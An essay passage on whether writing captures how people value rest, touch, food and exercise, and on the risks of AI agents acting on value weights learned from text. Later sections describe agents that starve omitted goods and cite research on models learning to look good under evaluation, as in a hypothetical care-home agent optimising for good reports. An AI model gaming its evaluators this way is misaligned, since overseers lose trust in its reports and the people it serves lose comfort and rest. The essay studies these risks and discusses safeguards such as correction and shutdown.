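Experience sampling avoids this problem because researchers ask about ordinary moments whether or not anyone would have chosen to write about them. In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues published a cheaper alternative called the day reconstruction method. People divide the previous day into episodes and report what they were doing in each one, who they were with and how they felt. Since they have to account for the whole day, they are as likely to include a quiet half-hour on the sofa as a quarrel at work. In the simple model, the chance of a mention is close to 1 for every episode.

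The participants, about 900 working women in Texas, reported the most positive feelings during sex and while socialising, with relaxing not far behind. Working and commuting came near the bottom. This supports the idea that touch and rest are among the better parts of an ordinary day, but one group of women cannot represent everyone. The method also misses some experiences of touch and rest. Nobody can report how it felt to be asleep, and a brief touch on the arm is not recorded separately when it happens during an episode that the participant has labelled "socialising".

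Neither the phrase counts nor the sleep experiments show whether people who write about rest say that it feels good or mostly say what it is good for. Much of the advice about sleep concerns memory, heart disease and performance at work, but advice is only one kind of writing about rest. To answer the question, researchers would have to collect passages about sleep, naps and sitting down from many kinds of writing, and record whether each one describes a pleasure, a complaint or a benefit.

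The answer would depend on the mixture. Suppose that 80% of passages about rest in advice articles concern health or productivity, compared with 10% in novels and diaries. If advice articles supply 70% of the passages, the overall share is

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.59

but if they supply only 30%, it falls to 0.31. These figures are invented too. They show that "what text says about rest" has no single answer, and that a developer who adds more novels to the training data could change what a model learns about rest without anyone writing a new word on the subject.

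### What obituaries mention

Obituaries, which Abdel Haq and colleagues mention as evidence of what people value, sum up a whole life and say what was good about it. In *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025) analysed American obituaries from 1998 to 2024, with an average length of about 175 words. They searched for words associated with ten values from a well-known theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The five most common were:

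| Value | Share of obituaries |
|---|---|
| Tradition, including religion | 80.17% |
| Benevolence, or care for people close to one | 75.73% |
| Universalism, or concern for all people and for nature | 36.07% |
| Self-direction, or independent thought and action | 29.68% |
| Hedonism, or pleasure and sensuous gratification | 28.29% |

The share of obituaries that mention a bodily pleasure is probably much lower than the 28%, almost 11 million, that were counted as mentioning hedonism. An obituary was counted if it contained even one word from the list for that value. Markowitz and colleagues give the example of someone who "enjoyed spreading happiness and laughter", which has little to do with touch or rest. The results cannot show how much lower the share is, because none of the ten values is specifically about the body.

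The figures for the leading values may also be inflated. "Wife", "mother" and "friend" are on the list for benevolence, so just saying who the dead woman was married to would count. An obituary that names the church holding the funeral might count towards tradition. The method records only whether a value appears, so one "enjoyed" counts as much as three paragraphs about hiking and good dinners.

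Even with a perfect count, researchers would have to allow for the purpose of obituaries, which relatives write to announce a death and honour the person in front of strangers. A widow might write about her husband's work on the parish council even if she misses his warmth in bed far more. A model that treated obituaries as a full account of a good life would learn what Americans think fit to praise in public, and could easily infer that rest hardly matters to them.

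The Covid-19 pandemic shows how much the praise in obituaries can differ from the way people behave. Three months after the pandemic began, words for benevolence had become clearly less common in obituaries, and they were still below their earlier level four years later. Yet Markowitz and colleagues cite evidence that people were more benevolent during this period. They suggest that isolation may have made it harder for relatives to describe acts of care. Words for hedonism also became slightly less common, perhaps because it seemed wrong to celebrate a person's pleasures while so many others were dying. The researchers say that both explanations are speculative. But a model that inferred people's behaviour directly from the obituaries of 2020 would have learned that Americans had begun to care less for each other, contrary to this evidence.

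## Does writing about food and movement record what people enjoy?

People write far more about food and exercise than about hugs or lying down. Language models can learn from many recipes, restaurant reviews, diet plans and race reports, but much of this writing may be about something other than enjoyment. A woman who posts her grandmother's recipe for lentil soup might mention her grandmother, the iron in the lentils and their low price, but not how good the soup is when she's hungry. A model could train on millions of such recipes and still learn little about how much people enjoy soup.

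This would matter less if the reasons people give were a good guide to what they enjoy. To test whether they are, psychologists have asked some people to write down their reasons before judging something, and compared their judgements with those of people who wrote about an unrelated subject.

### Giving reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with the opinions of experts. Trained tasters had already ranked 45 brands, and the researchers picked the ones that came 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, as JoVE, a publisher of science videos, explains. The procedure was:

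1. Each student tasted the five jams.
2. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university.
3. All the students rated how much they liked each jam.
4. The researchers correlated the students' rankings with the experts'.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks, reports the correlation between students' and experts' ratings of the jams. It was 0.55 for students who had written about their subject of study, but only 0.11 for those who had given reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

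Wilson and Schooler think that people often can't tell why they like something. When someone asks them, they mention whatever comes to mind easily and sounds sensible, such as how chunky or tart the jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit. Here is an invented example. A student's liking for a jam depends on its balance of sweet and sour, which she finds hard to describe, and on its texture, which she finds easy. She normally gives the balance a weight of 0.8 and the texture 0.2. Writing down her reasons reverses the weights:

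| | Balance (out of 10) | Texture (out of 10) | Usual liking | Liking after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam A | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Jam B | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

She now sincerely prefers jam B. In the real experiment, the liking that students expressed in their written reasons matched their ratings very closely. Newell and Shanks suggest in The MIT Press Reader that some students may have been trying to look consistent. Whatever the cause, this agreement means that someone who has only the written reasons can't tell that the writer would have preferred a different jam a few minutes earlier.

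The timing may have made the effect larger. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have fallen back on easy features because they no longer remembered the tastes well. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it suggests that notes made at the table might be a better guide than a review written the next morning.

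A successful replication would strengthen the jam result, but FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, an online list of replication attempts for studies from the journal that published it, does not include it. The list's compilers may have missed a replication. Wilson and Schooler found a similar pattern in a second study, in which 243 students chose university courses. Students who gave reasons and students who rated every feature of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than other students' choices did. Rating every feature also seemed to make the courses look more alike. Restaurants might also look more alike to diners when a website asks them to score food, service and decor separately.

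### Whether people regret what they reasoned their way into

Wilson himself later pointed out that disagreeing with experts about jam is hardly a mistake. A student who likes the brand the experts ranked 44th can buy it cheaply and be happy. A better test is whether people who give reasons before choosing stay satisfied with their choice.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, ran this test with posters. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster. All 43 then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and took one home.

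| | Wrote about something else | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose a painting | 95% | 64% |

An experimenter telephoned the women about three and a half weeks later. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied than the others on these measures combined. They had liked their posters at least as much as the others did when choosing them, so the dissatisfaction seems to have developed afterwards. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these women gradually returned to their usual way of judging pictures. It is probably easier to explain why a cat on a rope is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to look at every morning.

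If food works the same way, a written reason for liking a dish may record a short-lived preference. But the study asked 43 women about posters, so its result may not apply to food and can only suggest how large the effect is. The researchers also expect the effect mainly in people who know little about what they are judging. In earlier work by Wilson's group, giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot. An experienced cook who writes about soup may therefore describe her enjoyment more reliably than a student who knows little about jam.

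### Describing a wine

Wine is a test case for this idea about knowledge, because some people drink it for years without learning to describe it. Describing something, such as a face, can also make people worse at recognising it later, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. They suspect that people rely on their description instead of their memory of the thing itself.

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested 107 adults. Of these, 39 seldom or never drank red wine, 43 drank it regularly but had little or no training, and 25 were experts, mostly people who had worked in the wine trade. Everyone tasted a red wine for a minute. For the next four minutes, half of them described it in as much detail as they could while the rest did a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. The score was

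score = rating of the original wine − average rating of the other three

so someone who gave the original a 6 and the others 2, 3 and 4 would score 3. A perfect score is 6, and a score of 0 means that the person could not tell the wines apart.

Describing the wine made the regular drinkers worse at recognising it. It made no difference to the experts, and people who seldom drank red wine did slightly better after describing it, although this could have been chance. The pattern fits the idea that describing a wine impairs recognition when people can taste much more than they can put into words. But the pattern appeared only in the first of two rounds.

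Later results are mixed. Jarrett (2009), in *Practising describing wines could help you become a connoisseur*, reports that the psychologists Hughson and Boakes tried to repeat the effect with 20 novices and 20 experienced but untrained drinkers. Describing the wine helped both groups to recognise it. Jarrett notes that the comparison group, which did crosswords, may have been at a disadvantage, because crosswords can interfere with memory for faces. The original finding about faces has held up better. Alogna et al. (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories. People who described a bank robber were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up if they wrote the description straight after watching the robbery, and 16 points less likely if they wrote it 20 minutes later.

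For wine, then, the evidence that describing a taste damages the memory of it is weak. That evidence also concerns recognition, and someone can enjoy a wine without being able to pick it out of four. Melcher and Schooler's data are more useful for showing that the ability to taste has little to do with the ability to describe. Among people who did the crossword, the regular drinkers recognised the wine about as well as the experts, but they averaged 1.9 points on a short quiz about wine knowledge, while the experts averaged 3.8. Most people who enjoy wine are presumably more like the regular drinkers, but experts write the books and tasting notes.

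Wine tasting notes may not tell readers much about how a wine tastes. In a 2007 experiment by Roman Weil, people who could tell two wines apart tried to match one of them to the right tasting note out of two. About half succeeded, which is what chance would produce. A model trained on tasting notes will learn to write fluently about cherries, tobacco and round tannins, but it may learn much less about the pleasure of drinking wine with friends, which the notes aren't meant to describe.

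### What restaurant reviewers write about

Restaurant reviews come closer to describing ordinary eating. Jurafsky, Chahuneau and colleagues (2014), in *Narrative framing of consumer sentiment in online restaurant reviews*, analysed the language of 900,000 reviews and found that the one-star ones resemble accounts of trauma. Marginal Revolution's *The language of restaurant reviews* (2014) quotes a newspaper report that these reviewers used the past tense and plural pronouns such as "we" unusually often, as bloggers did in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to a passage quoted in Wei's *Narrative framing in restaurant reviews*, the one-star reviewers were overwhelmingly telling stories about bad experiences "rather than discussing food". Many of those experiences involved the service.

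A one-star rating is therefore poor evidence that the food was bad. A model that learned from these reviews what makes a meal unpleasant would learn mainly about service. This may accurately reflect the diners' experience, because a rude waiter can ruin an evening and good food seldom makes up for it. But the model would learn little about what food people dislike, as distinct from what restaurants they dislike.

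Good reviews do discuss the food. In an interview with Hirshon, the host of the radio programme Science Update, Jurafsky contrasted the bad reviews with good ones that have lines like "I love the appetizers here!" This line reports enjoyment directly, without showing how strong it was. According to the newspaper report, four-star reviews used vague positive words and had a less varied vocabulary than one-star reviews. A model can easily learn from such reviews that people like appetizers, but it would have trouble learning how much more they like one appetizer than another.

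Praise also varies with the price of the restaurant. Reviewers of expensive places often used metaphors of sex and sensual pleasure, while reviewers of cheap places wrote about cravings and addiction. *The sultry language of online food reviews* (Darcie, 2014) quotes one example of the former, "orgasmic pastry". The two groups may have enjoyed their food equally and just followed different conventions, but their words have different literal meanings. A craving is wanting, in Berridge's sense, and someone can regularly crave chips but find them slightly disappointing. A model that treated "addictive" and "orgasmic" as two words for "very good" would lose that distinction, while one that took both literally would misunderstand what eating a meal is usually like.

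Reviewers also write about where food comes from, which is easier to describe than its taste. Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky (2023), in *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews*, studied 2.1 million Yelp reviews. They used software to analyse the grammar of each sentence and distinguish a complaint about a stinky restaurant from a mention of stinky tofu, a dish. After allowing for restaurant quality and neighbourhood, they found that reviewers were more likely to call immigrant cuisines authentic or traditional, and to describe non-European ones as exotic, cheap or dirty. Reviews they generated with language models showed similar tendencies.

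This is direct evidence that models pick up an articulate proxy from writing about food. "Authentic" describes a dish's origin, and many people enjoy pizza that isn't authentic. If a model has learned that authenticity makes Mexican food good and refinement makes French food good, it may recommend restaurants for reasons that have little to do with how much anyone will enjoy the meal.

### What explaining does to a pleasure

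Writing a review may also change how the reviewer feels about the meal. Moore's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Some Things Are Better Left Unsaid*, found that people who explain a good experience can come to rate it lower and become less willing to repeat or recommend it. Explaining a bad experience can make it seem less bad. In an example from TIME's *The Complex Psychology of a Yelp Review*, a diner who works out that the service was slow because an oven had broken becomes less angry and rates the restaurant higher. Delight can fade in the same way if someone works out that the cake was so good because it contained twice the usual butter.

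Moore found that explaining why one likes something lowers the rating only for experiences that people have for pleasure or emotion, such as meals and films. For useful things, explaining raises the rating. Someone who explains that she likes a memory stick because it holds all her files has confirmed that it does its job. This difference matters for any learner that depends on text, because the explanations it needs to understand why people value a meal can make the writer value the meal less.

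In *How Word of Mouth Influences the Storyteller*, Jiang and van Laer (2016) tried to repeat the finding with Chinese participants. As before, explaining pleasant experiences generally lowered participants' ratings of them, though by less than among North Americans. So the effect does not seem to be limited to one country, but its size probably depends on how people usually talk about pleasure.

Moore found a different effect from Wilson and Schooler. In the poster study, giving reasons raised some ratings and lowered others, depending on which features the women found easy to describe, which changed the poster they preferred. In Moore's studies, explaining an experience led people to rate good ones less highly and bad ones less harshly. This would leave the ranking of foods roughly unchanged, so a model trained on such reviews could still learn which dishes people prefer but underestimate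 how strongly they prefer them.

Writing may also make people express less enthusiasm. *Expression Modalities*, by Berger, Rocklage and Packard, compares spoken and written attitudes and finds that the written ones are less emotional, apparently because writers have more time to think about what to say. People mostly discuss food aloud, and hardly any of that speech reaches the text that models learn from.

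### How far writing about food can be trusted

Much writing about food describes enjoyment without trying to explain it. Novelists describe a hungry child eating bread, diarists record a good breakfast, and people post on forums that they have had the best peach of their lives. These writers don't have to list reasons, so the jam experiment gives little reason to doubt them. They also tend to mention details that recipes omit, such as how hungry the eater was. Hunger strongly affects how pleasant food is, so a paragraph about bread in a novel may teach a model more about enjoyment than a hundred bread recipes.

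People also use reviews to choose restaurants, and would presumably stop if the reviews were useless. This mostly supports the average star rating, since diners may look at the stars and skip the explanations. A high rating also attracts customers, so a full restaurant does not independently confirm that the food is good.

The research on jam, posters and explanations is also published, so a model has probably processed many accounts of the jam experiment and can warn a user against overthinking a menu. But to correct a particular review, it would have to estimate how much the reviewer's stated reasons differ from what she enjoyed, which it cannot do from a general warning.

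On balance, writing about food is a reasonable guide to which foods people like. It is less reliable about how much they like them, especially since praise is vague, and the reasons people give warrant caution. The brownie recipes that ChatGPT scored generously fit this pattern, although they prove little by themselves. Developers could check some of this with data they may already have, because many websites let customers leave star ratings without writing anything. Those customers resemble the students who did not give reasons for liking the jams. If their ratings ranked the same dishes differently from reviewers' ratings, that would suggest that writing had changed what people reported, provided the two groups had similar tastes to begin with.

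### What people expect from exercise and walks

A further problem with movement is that people about to exercise tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy it. *The Invisible Benefits of Exercise* (Ruby, Dunn and colleagues, 2011) describes four studies in which 279 adults either predicted how much they would enjoy exercising or reported how they felt afterward. The underestimate appeared across many kinds of exercise, from yoga and Pilates to aerobics and weight training, in both moderate and hard workouts, and whether people exercised alone or in a group.

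The researchers think people give too much weight to the beginning of a workout, which is often the worst part. Someone deciding whether to run thinks about the cold pavement and stiff legs of the first five minutes and forgets how the next half-hour usually feels. When the researchers changed how much the beginning counted in people's predictions, the predictions became more favourable.

Nisbet and Zelenski (2011), in *Underestimating Nearby Nature*, found that people make a similar error about gentle walks outdoors. In two experiments, people walked either in natural surroundings near their university or indoors. Those who walked outdoors ended up much happier than those who walked indoors. Others who only predicted how they would feel underestimated the benefit of being outdoors. An unpleasant start is a less convincing explanation here, since the first five minutes of a gentle walk are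 rarely unpleasant. Perhaps people just don't expect a short walk near home to improve their mood.

Both studies compare predictions with what people reported after they had finished. People who have just stopped exercising may report enjoyment that comes partly from the relief of stopping, especially after a hard workout rather than a walk. People who volunteer for a study of exercise may also like it more than most. Still, the two studies found results in the same direction with very different activities, so the results are probably not due to something unusual about the gym or the riverside path.

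Because of these errors, what a model learns about exercise depends on whether people wrote before or after it. "Ugh, spin class tonight" and "so glad I went" could come from the same woman on the same day, but only the second message records how she felt afterwards. People write New Year's resolutions, training plans and excuses for staying at home before any exercise. A model that learned mainly from such writing would learn people's expectations of exercise, which are too low.

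### What people write once they have exercised

Writing done after exercise has its own gaps. A runner's log may give the distance, the pace and a remark about her knee. Watches and phones record distance and pace automatically, but no device records the warmth in her legs or the pleasure of running downhill. Advice about exercise often concerns weight and health. These examples give the impression that writing about exercise is nearly all about results, but checking this would require sorting a large sample of race reports, advice articles, novels and forum posts by whether they mention pleasure, health, weight or achievement.

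A count would not settle everything, because results and enjoyment are harder to separate for movement than for food. Someone who trains for a year and finishes a marathon may enjoy having finished more than any kilometre of the race, so the achievement is itself part of what she values. Results can also be indirect evidence of pleasure. A runner who planned 8 km and logged 12 was probably enjoying herself. Some writers mention both the benefit and the pleasure, as in the life story about the mountain-biking couple.

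People who write about exercise for fun also tend to be the ones who enjoy it. The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 people take up running, of whom 30 come to rate it 6 out of 7 and the other 70 rate it 3. The true average is

(0.3 × 6) + (0.7 × 3) = 3.9

If the 30 enthusiasts write 80% of the posts on a running forum, the average in the posts is

(0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 3) = 5.4

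A model trained on the forum would greatly overestimate how much most beginners like running, while one trained on people's plans and excuses would underestimate it. Training on both might make the average prediction more accurate, but only by chance, and the model would still be wrong about particular people unless it could determine who was writing and when.

As with food, models can learn from the corrective research. A chatbot may well tell a reluctant user that people usually enjoy exercise more than they expect. That is good advice on average, but it could be bad advice for someone who has tried the gym ten times and hated it every time. Researchers could test whether a model has learned more than the general rule by asking it to estimate numerically how much a group of beginners will expect to enjoy their first ice-skating lesson and how much they will say they enjoyed it afterwards.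 They could then run the lesson and compare the model's estimates with the beginners' ratings.

Writing about movement is most reliable when people describe a particular outing soon after it ended and the reader knows something about them. It is least reliable about whether someone who doesn't exercise would enjoy starting. It may also miss a great deal of ordinary movement, such as stretching after a long drive or walking to the shops on a fine morning, because there is no time or distance worth recording and people would seldom call it exercise. Nisbet and Zelenski tested similar short outdoor walks, and people underestimated how good they would feel even when asked directly.

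## What follows if an AI system acts on values learned from text?

If a chatbot underrates an afternoon rest, it gives slightly bad advice, which the user can ignore. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking appointments and ordering food, could fill the afternoon with something else. To plan someone's week, an agent has to give a weight to each thing the person values, even if nobody wrote the weights down. If it learned the weights mostly from text, it may give too little weight to things people value but seldom write about.

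### Dividing sixteen hours

Suppose that a woman works eight hours a day and has the other 16 to divide between conversation and rest, which includes sleep. Both have diminishing returns, so going from one hour to two adds as much benefit as going from four to eight. Logarithms have this property:

benefit = *w* ln *c* + (1 − *w*) ln *r*

Here *c* is the hours of conversation, *r* is the hours of rest, and *w* is the weight of conversation. A little more conversation adds *w* ÷ *c* per hour, and a little more rest adds (1 − *w*) ÷ *r*. In the best plan these two rates are equal, so each good gets a share of the hours equal to its weight. The woman's true weights are 0.5 each, so she should have 8 hours of each.

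Now suppose that an agent has learned weights of 0.9 for conversation and 0.1 for rest. It gives her 14.4 hours of conversation and 1.6 of rest. By her true weights, this is as good as an equal split of

√(14.4 × 1.6) = 4.8 hours each

Since she could have had 8 hours of each, the plan is as bad for her as cutting both goods by 40%. Other errors give these results:

| Learned weight of rest | Hours of rest | Loss, as a cut in both goods |
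|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 8.0 | None |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Small errors do little harm here. In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4's direct answers undervalued avoiding hardship at work by about 31%. If an agent undervalued rest relative to conversation by the same proportion, the woman would get about 6.5 hours of rest and lose less than 2%.

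A large error can also go unnoticed in a test. The agent with the wrong weights and the woman both choose a day with 10 hours of conversation and 6 of rest over one with 4 hours of conversation and 12 of rest. The error does harm only when the agent can choose any split. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any outcome in which no good can increase without another decreasing, some objective that rewards every good ranks that outcome highest. In the paper's example, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof shows that such objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

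### When a small error does great harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a case in which even a slight error is disastrous. Here is an everyday version with invented numbers. A man has 100 ordinary days worth 0 to him, then a day of packing worth −1, then a day at a mountain spa worth 20. Over the whole cycle, his days are worth on average

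(−1 + 20) ÷ 102 = 0.19

His agent has observed that he always packs before he goes away, and wrongly scores a day of packing at +1. By that scoring, his usual cycle is worth (1 + 20) ÷ 102, or about 0.21 a day, while packing every day is worth 1 a day. The agent therefore has him pack every day and never leave, though each of those days is actually worth −1 to him.

The error was only 2 points, on a scale where the spa scores 20. It does so much harm because the man can pack as often as he likes but can seldom go to the spa. Marklund and his co-authors prove the result only for simple cases like this one, though they expect it to hold in more complex ones. Nobody would keep packing for long, but someone might stay on a joyless diet if an agent treated the diet as good in itself.

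### Leaving a good out altogether

An agent's objective may also omit a good entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps improving its score.

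Their first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the objective omits rest and the woman still has ten minutes of it. The agent could raise its score by turning those ten minutes into conversation, so the process has not settled.

This need not be a disaster, because an omitted attribute might hardly matter. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is one. For every level of wellbeing, the set of states of the world that resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually take the person below any given level of wellbeing, as long as an omitted attribute can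 fall far enough. If it fails, there is no such guarantee.

Diminishing returns are the main reason why the condition might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it does if the following are all true:

- the benefit of a little more of an attribute, divided by the resources it uses, never rises as the attribute increases, and shrinks towards zero;
- the benefits and costs of different attributes simply add up;
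- the resources needed for a little more of an attribute never fall below some fixed amount.

Much the same happens in the 16-hour example. If rest has a weight of zero, it falls to nothing, and no amount of conversation can make up for the lost rest.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. People who get no rest eventually fall asleep. If the woman's body forces her to sleep for five hours, even an agent that gives rest no weight leaves her with 11 hours of conversation and 5 of rest, a loss of about 7%. Whether she loses at all also depends on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, total value is the sum of two goods, and an agent that maximises one of them ends with 4.25 units of it and none of the other. This is an improvement for someone who began with 2 units of each, but a loss for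 someone who began with 3 of each.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if people now have more than the minimum of some omitted good, and if every possible world with only the minimum of it would be worse than the present one. If the condition holds, optimisation will eventually make things worse than they are now. It seems plausible for rest and for touch, since few people would accept a life without either in exchange for any amount of conversation. Neither Neth's result nor the original theorem shows how quickly the harm arrives, so it could take a long time.

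### A life that reads well

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent chooses a retired man's flat, plans his days and spends his budget, using what it learned from text about a good retirement. He sees friends most evenings, studies Italian, volunteers at a food bank and eats meals rich in iron. His flat is close to the concert hall, but it is draughty and has no bath, and the agent saved money on the mattress. He eats quickly because his Italian class starts at seven, and apart from handshakes nobody has touched him for months.

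His daughter could read an accurate account of his week and think he was flourishing. So could another AI system the developer uses to assess the agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in training. At first a model's score follows the quality of its work, but later the model learns to look good under evaluation without achieving what its developers want. If evaluators only read descriptions, the easiest improvements are likely to be those that show up in descriptions.

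There are good reasons to doubt this scenario. Models have probably learned from complaints about insomnia that sleep matters. Heylighen (2026) also argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models, unlike the maximisers in these theorems, continue text in plausible ways, and that human writers' values influence what is plausible. A model that writes a timetable this way will include a night's sleep because people's timetables do. This is a strong reason to doubt that a model would plan only 1.6 hours of rest. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model would choose a draughty flat or a life without touch, since plausible descriptions of a good retirement may not mention draughts or touch. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, so an agent may optimise more than Heylighen's description suggests.

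### Objecting, choosing and being asked

The retired man would probably not put up with his week for long. He can buy a better mattress, skip Italian or switch the agent off. He can do any of this without explaining himself, just as tired people usually go to bed without first working out why sleep is good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that this kind of intervention can work in their model too. At regular intervals, a person either turns the agent off or gives it a new objective that includes the attributes for which a small increase would help the person most. If the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, each round is guaranteed to be an improvement until small increases in the attributes that matter most would all help equally. Another safeguard is to forbid the agent from changing anything its objective omits. An agent that may not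 change the woman's eight hours of rest can't harm her by undervaluing it. However, this safeguard is hard to apply to goods that nobody thought to list.

Developers can also limit how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 picks at random from the half of all possible splits that it scores highest. The average benefit to the woman is then equivalent to about 5.9 hours of each good, instead of 4.8. If the weights had been right, choosing this way would have reduced her average benefit by about 4%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains why the top-scoring option can be worse than one that merely scores well. If huge errors in a measure are common compared with hugely good outcomes, the highest-scoring options are mostly ones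 whose scores are badly wrong.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar case for limiting what a system can do. They note that most known examples of systems exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless, and designers could usually correct the objective. The danger grows as a system with a fixed objective becomes more capable. Under the conditions they set out, limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

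An agent that is uncertain of its weights does less harm even before anyone corrects it. Suppose it thinks the weight of conversation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Its best plan uses the average, 0.7, which gives the woman 11.2 hours of conversation and 4.8 of rest. If the true weight is 0.5, she loses 8% instead of 40%. If it is 0.9, she loses about 11%. An agent that is certain rest has no weight has no reason to ask her, but this one can avoid either loss by asking which weight is right, which is clearly worth a minute of her time.

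### When the safeguards fail

The guarantee for regular correction assumes that people know which attributes they are most short of, but someone who is short of sleep or touch may not know it. If the retired man asks for more company because he feels low, his agent will book more dinners. The agent will have followed his correction, but he will still lack the sleep or touch he needs.

Questions in words can have the same defect. If the agent asks the man what matters to him, he will probably mention friends, learning and being useful, which the agent already overweights. If it asks for his reasons, he may start to prefer what he can justify, as the students who wrote about jam did. A better agent would rely less on explanations. It could leave one evening free each week for a month, then ask how he felt on those evenings and on the others. He would only need to notice a difference, though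 he might not connect it with rest.

Slow change is another difficulty. An agent that cut a person's daily rest by one more minute each day would have cut it by six hours within a year, but there would be little to object to on any single day. The person might also get used to feeling tired and rate their days as normal.

Some people cannot object or leave. A baby cannot switch off a scheduling system, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to say that a room is cold. In a care home, the agent would probably take instructions from the manager, who reads reports of activities and meals. The risk is greatest here, because bodily comfort may be much of what a resident still enjoys, and the person who corrects the agent does not feel the cold. Care homes could have this problem without AI, but an agent that optimised for good reports might make it worse.

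### What other kinds of data would add

Developers could also improve the weights themselves. The main proposals supply different things:

| Source | What it would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | How ordinary moments feel, including those nobody writes about | What people would give up for them |
| Observed choices | What people do give up | Whether they enjoy what they choose |
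| Physiological records | The state of the body, such as its temperature | Whether the person likes that state |
| A robot body | Direct contact with heat, pressure and effort | Whether anything is good or bad for the robot |
| Value mechanisms of its own | Something at stake for the system | Whether its needs resemble people's |

Experience sampling is the best way to correct for text leaving out touch and rest, but high average ratings for rest do not measure what an extra hour would be worth. The eighth hour of sleep may add much less than the second. To estimate how much weight to give rest, researchers would need ratings from the same people on days when they had different amounts of it.

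People's choices give more direct evidence of how much they value something, but are hard to interpret. In an example from Marklund and colleagues' paper on means and ends, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Common methods of learning from choices do not distinguish these cases. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people choose between single steps with the future in mind, a standard method learns how much good each step leads to and treats this as how good the step is in itself. A simple test would be to offer Alice ice cream as healthy as the vegetables. If she switches, she was probably eating the vegetables for her health.

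People also choose badly by their own standards. Cross and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out an irrational person's preferences from behaviour alone. Someone who stays up late watching television may value it more than sleep or may lack self-control, and the choice looks the same either way. Their ratings the next day would help to distinguish the two explanations, which is a reason to collect both choices and ratings from the same people.

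Physiological records would supply details that writers often leave out, such as whether a bather was cold. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* suggests fitting people with many sensors and training AI systems on the results, or using the data to build detailed simulations of the body. The paper acknowledges that wearing so much equipment would be a burden, but it also explains why better questionnaires may not be enough. People's accuracy at sensing their own bodies does not always match how sensitive they say they are, and people with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying and describing their feelings, tend to be confused about bodily sensations as well. Sensors such as thermometers avoid these problems, but they don't measure whether a person enjoys the warmth.

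A practical study could therefore record a bather's temperature, ask how pleasant the bath is, and offer a small payment to get out early. These measurements would be imperfect, but the weights estimated from them don't need to be exact. In the 16-hour example, halving the error in the weight of rest, from 0.4 to 0.2, reduces the loss from 40% to 8%.

### Whether a body would be enough

Abe and colleagues also consider robots that imitate the internal structure of the human body, and even AI systems connected to a human brain, so that person and machine experience the body's internal states together. They regard the second idea as raising serious ethical questions. Heylighen argues that a body alone would not give a machine anything like feelings:

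1. A living organism has to keep taking in resources and repairing itself, or it dies.
2. Natural selection has given organisms internal mechanisms that steer them away from danger before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous.
3. A robot's body is mostly hard, inert material. Apart from its sensors, it doesn't react to changes in temperature or chemistry, and it needs only electricity.
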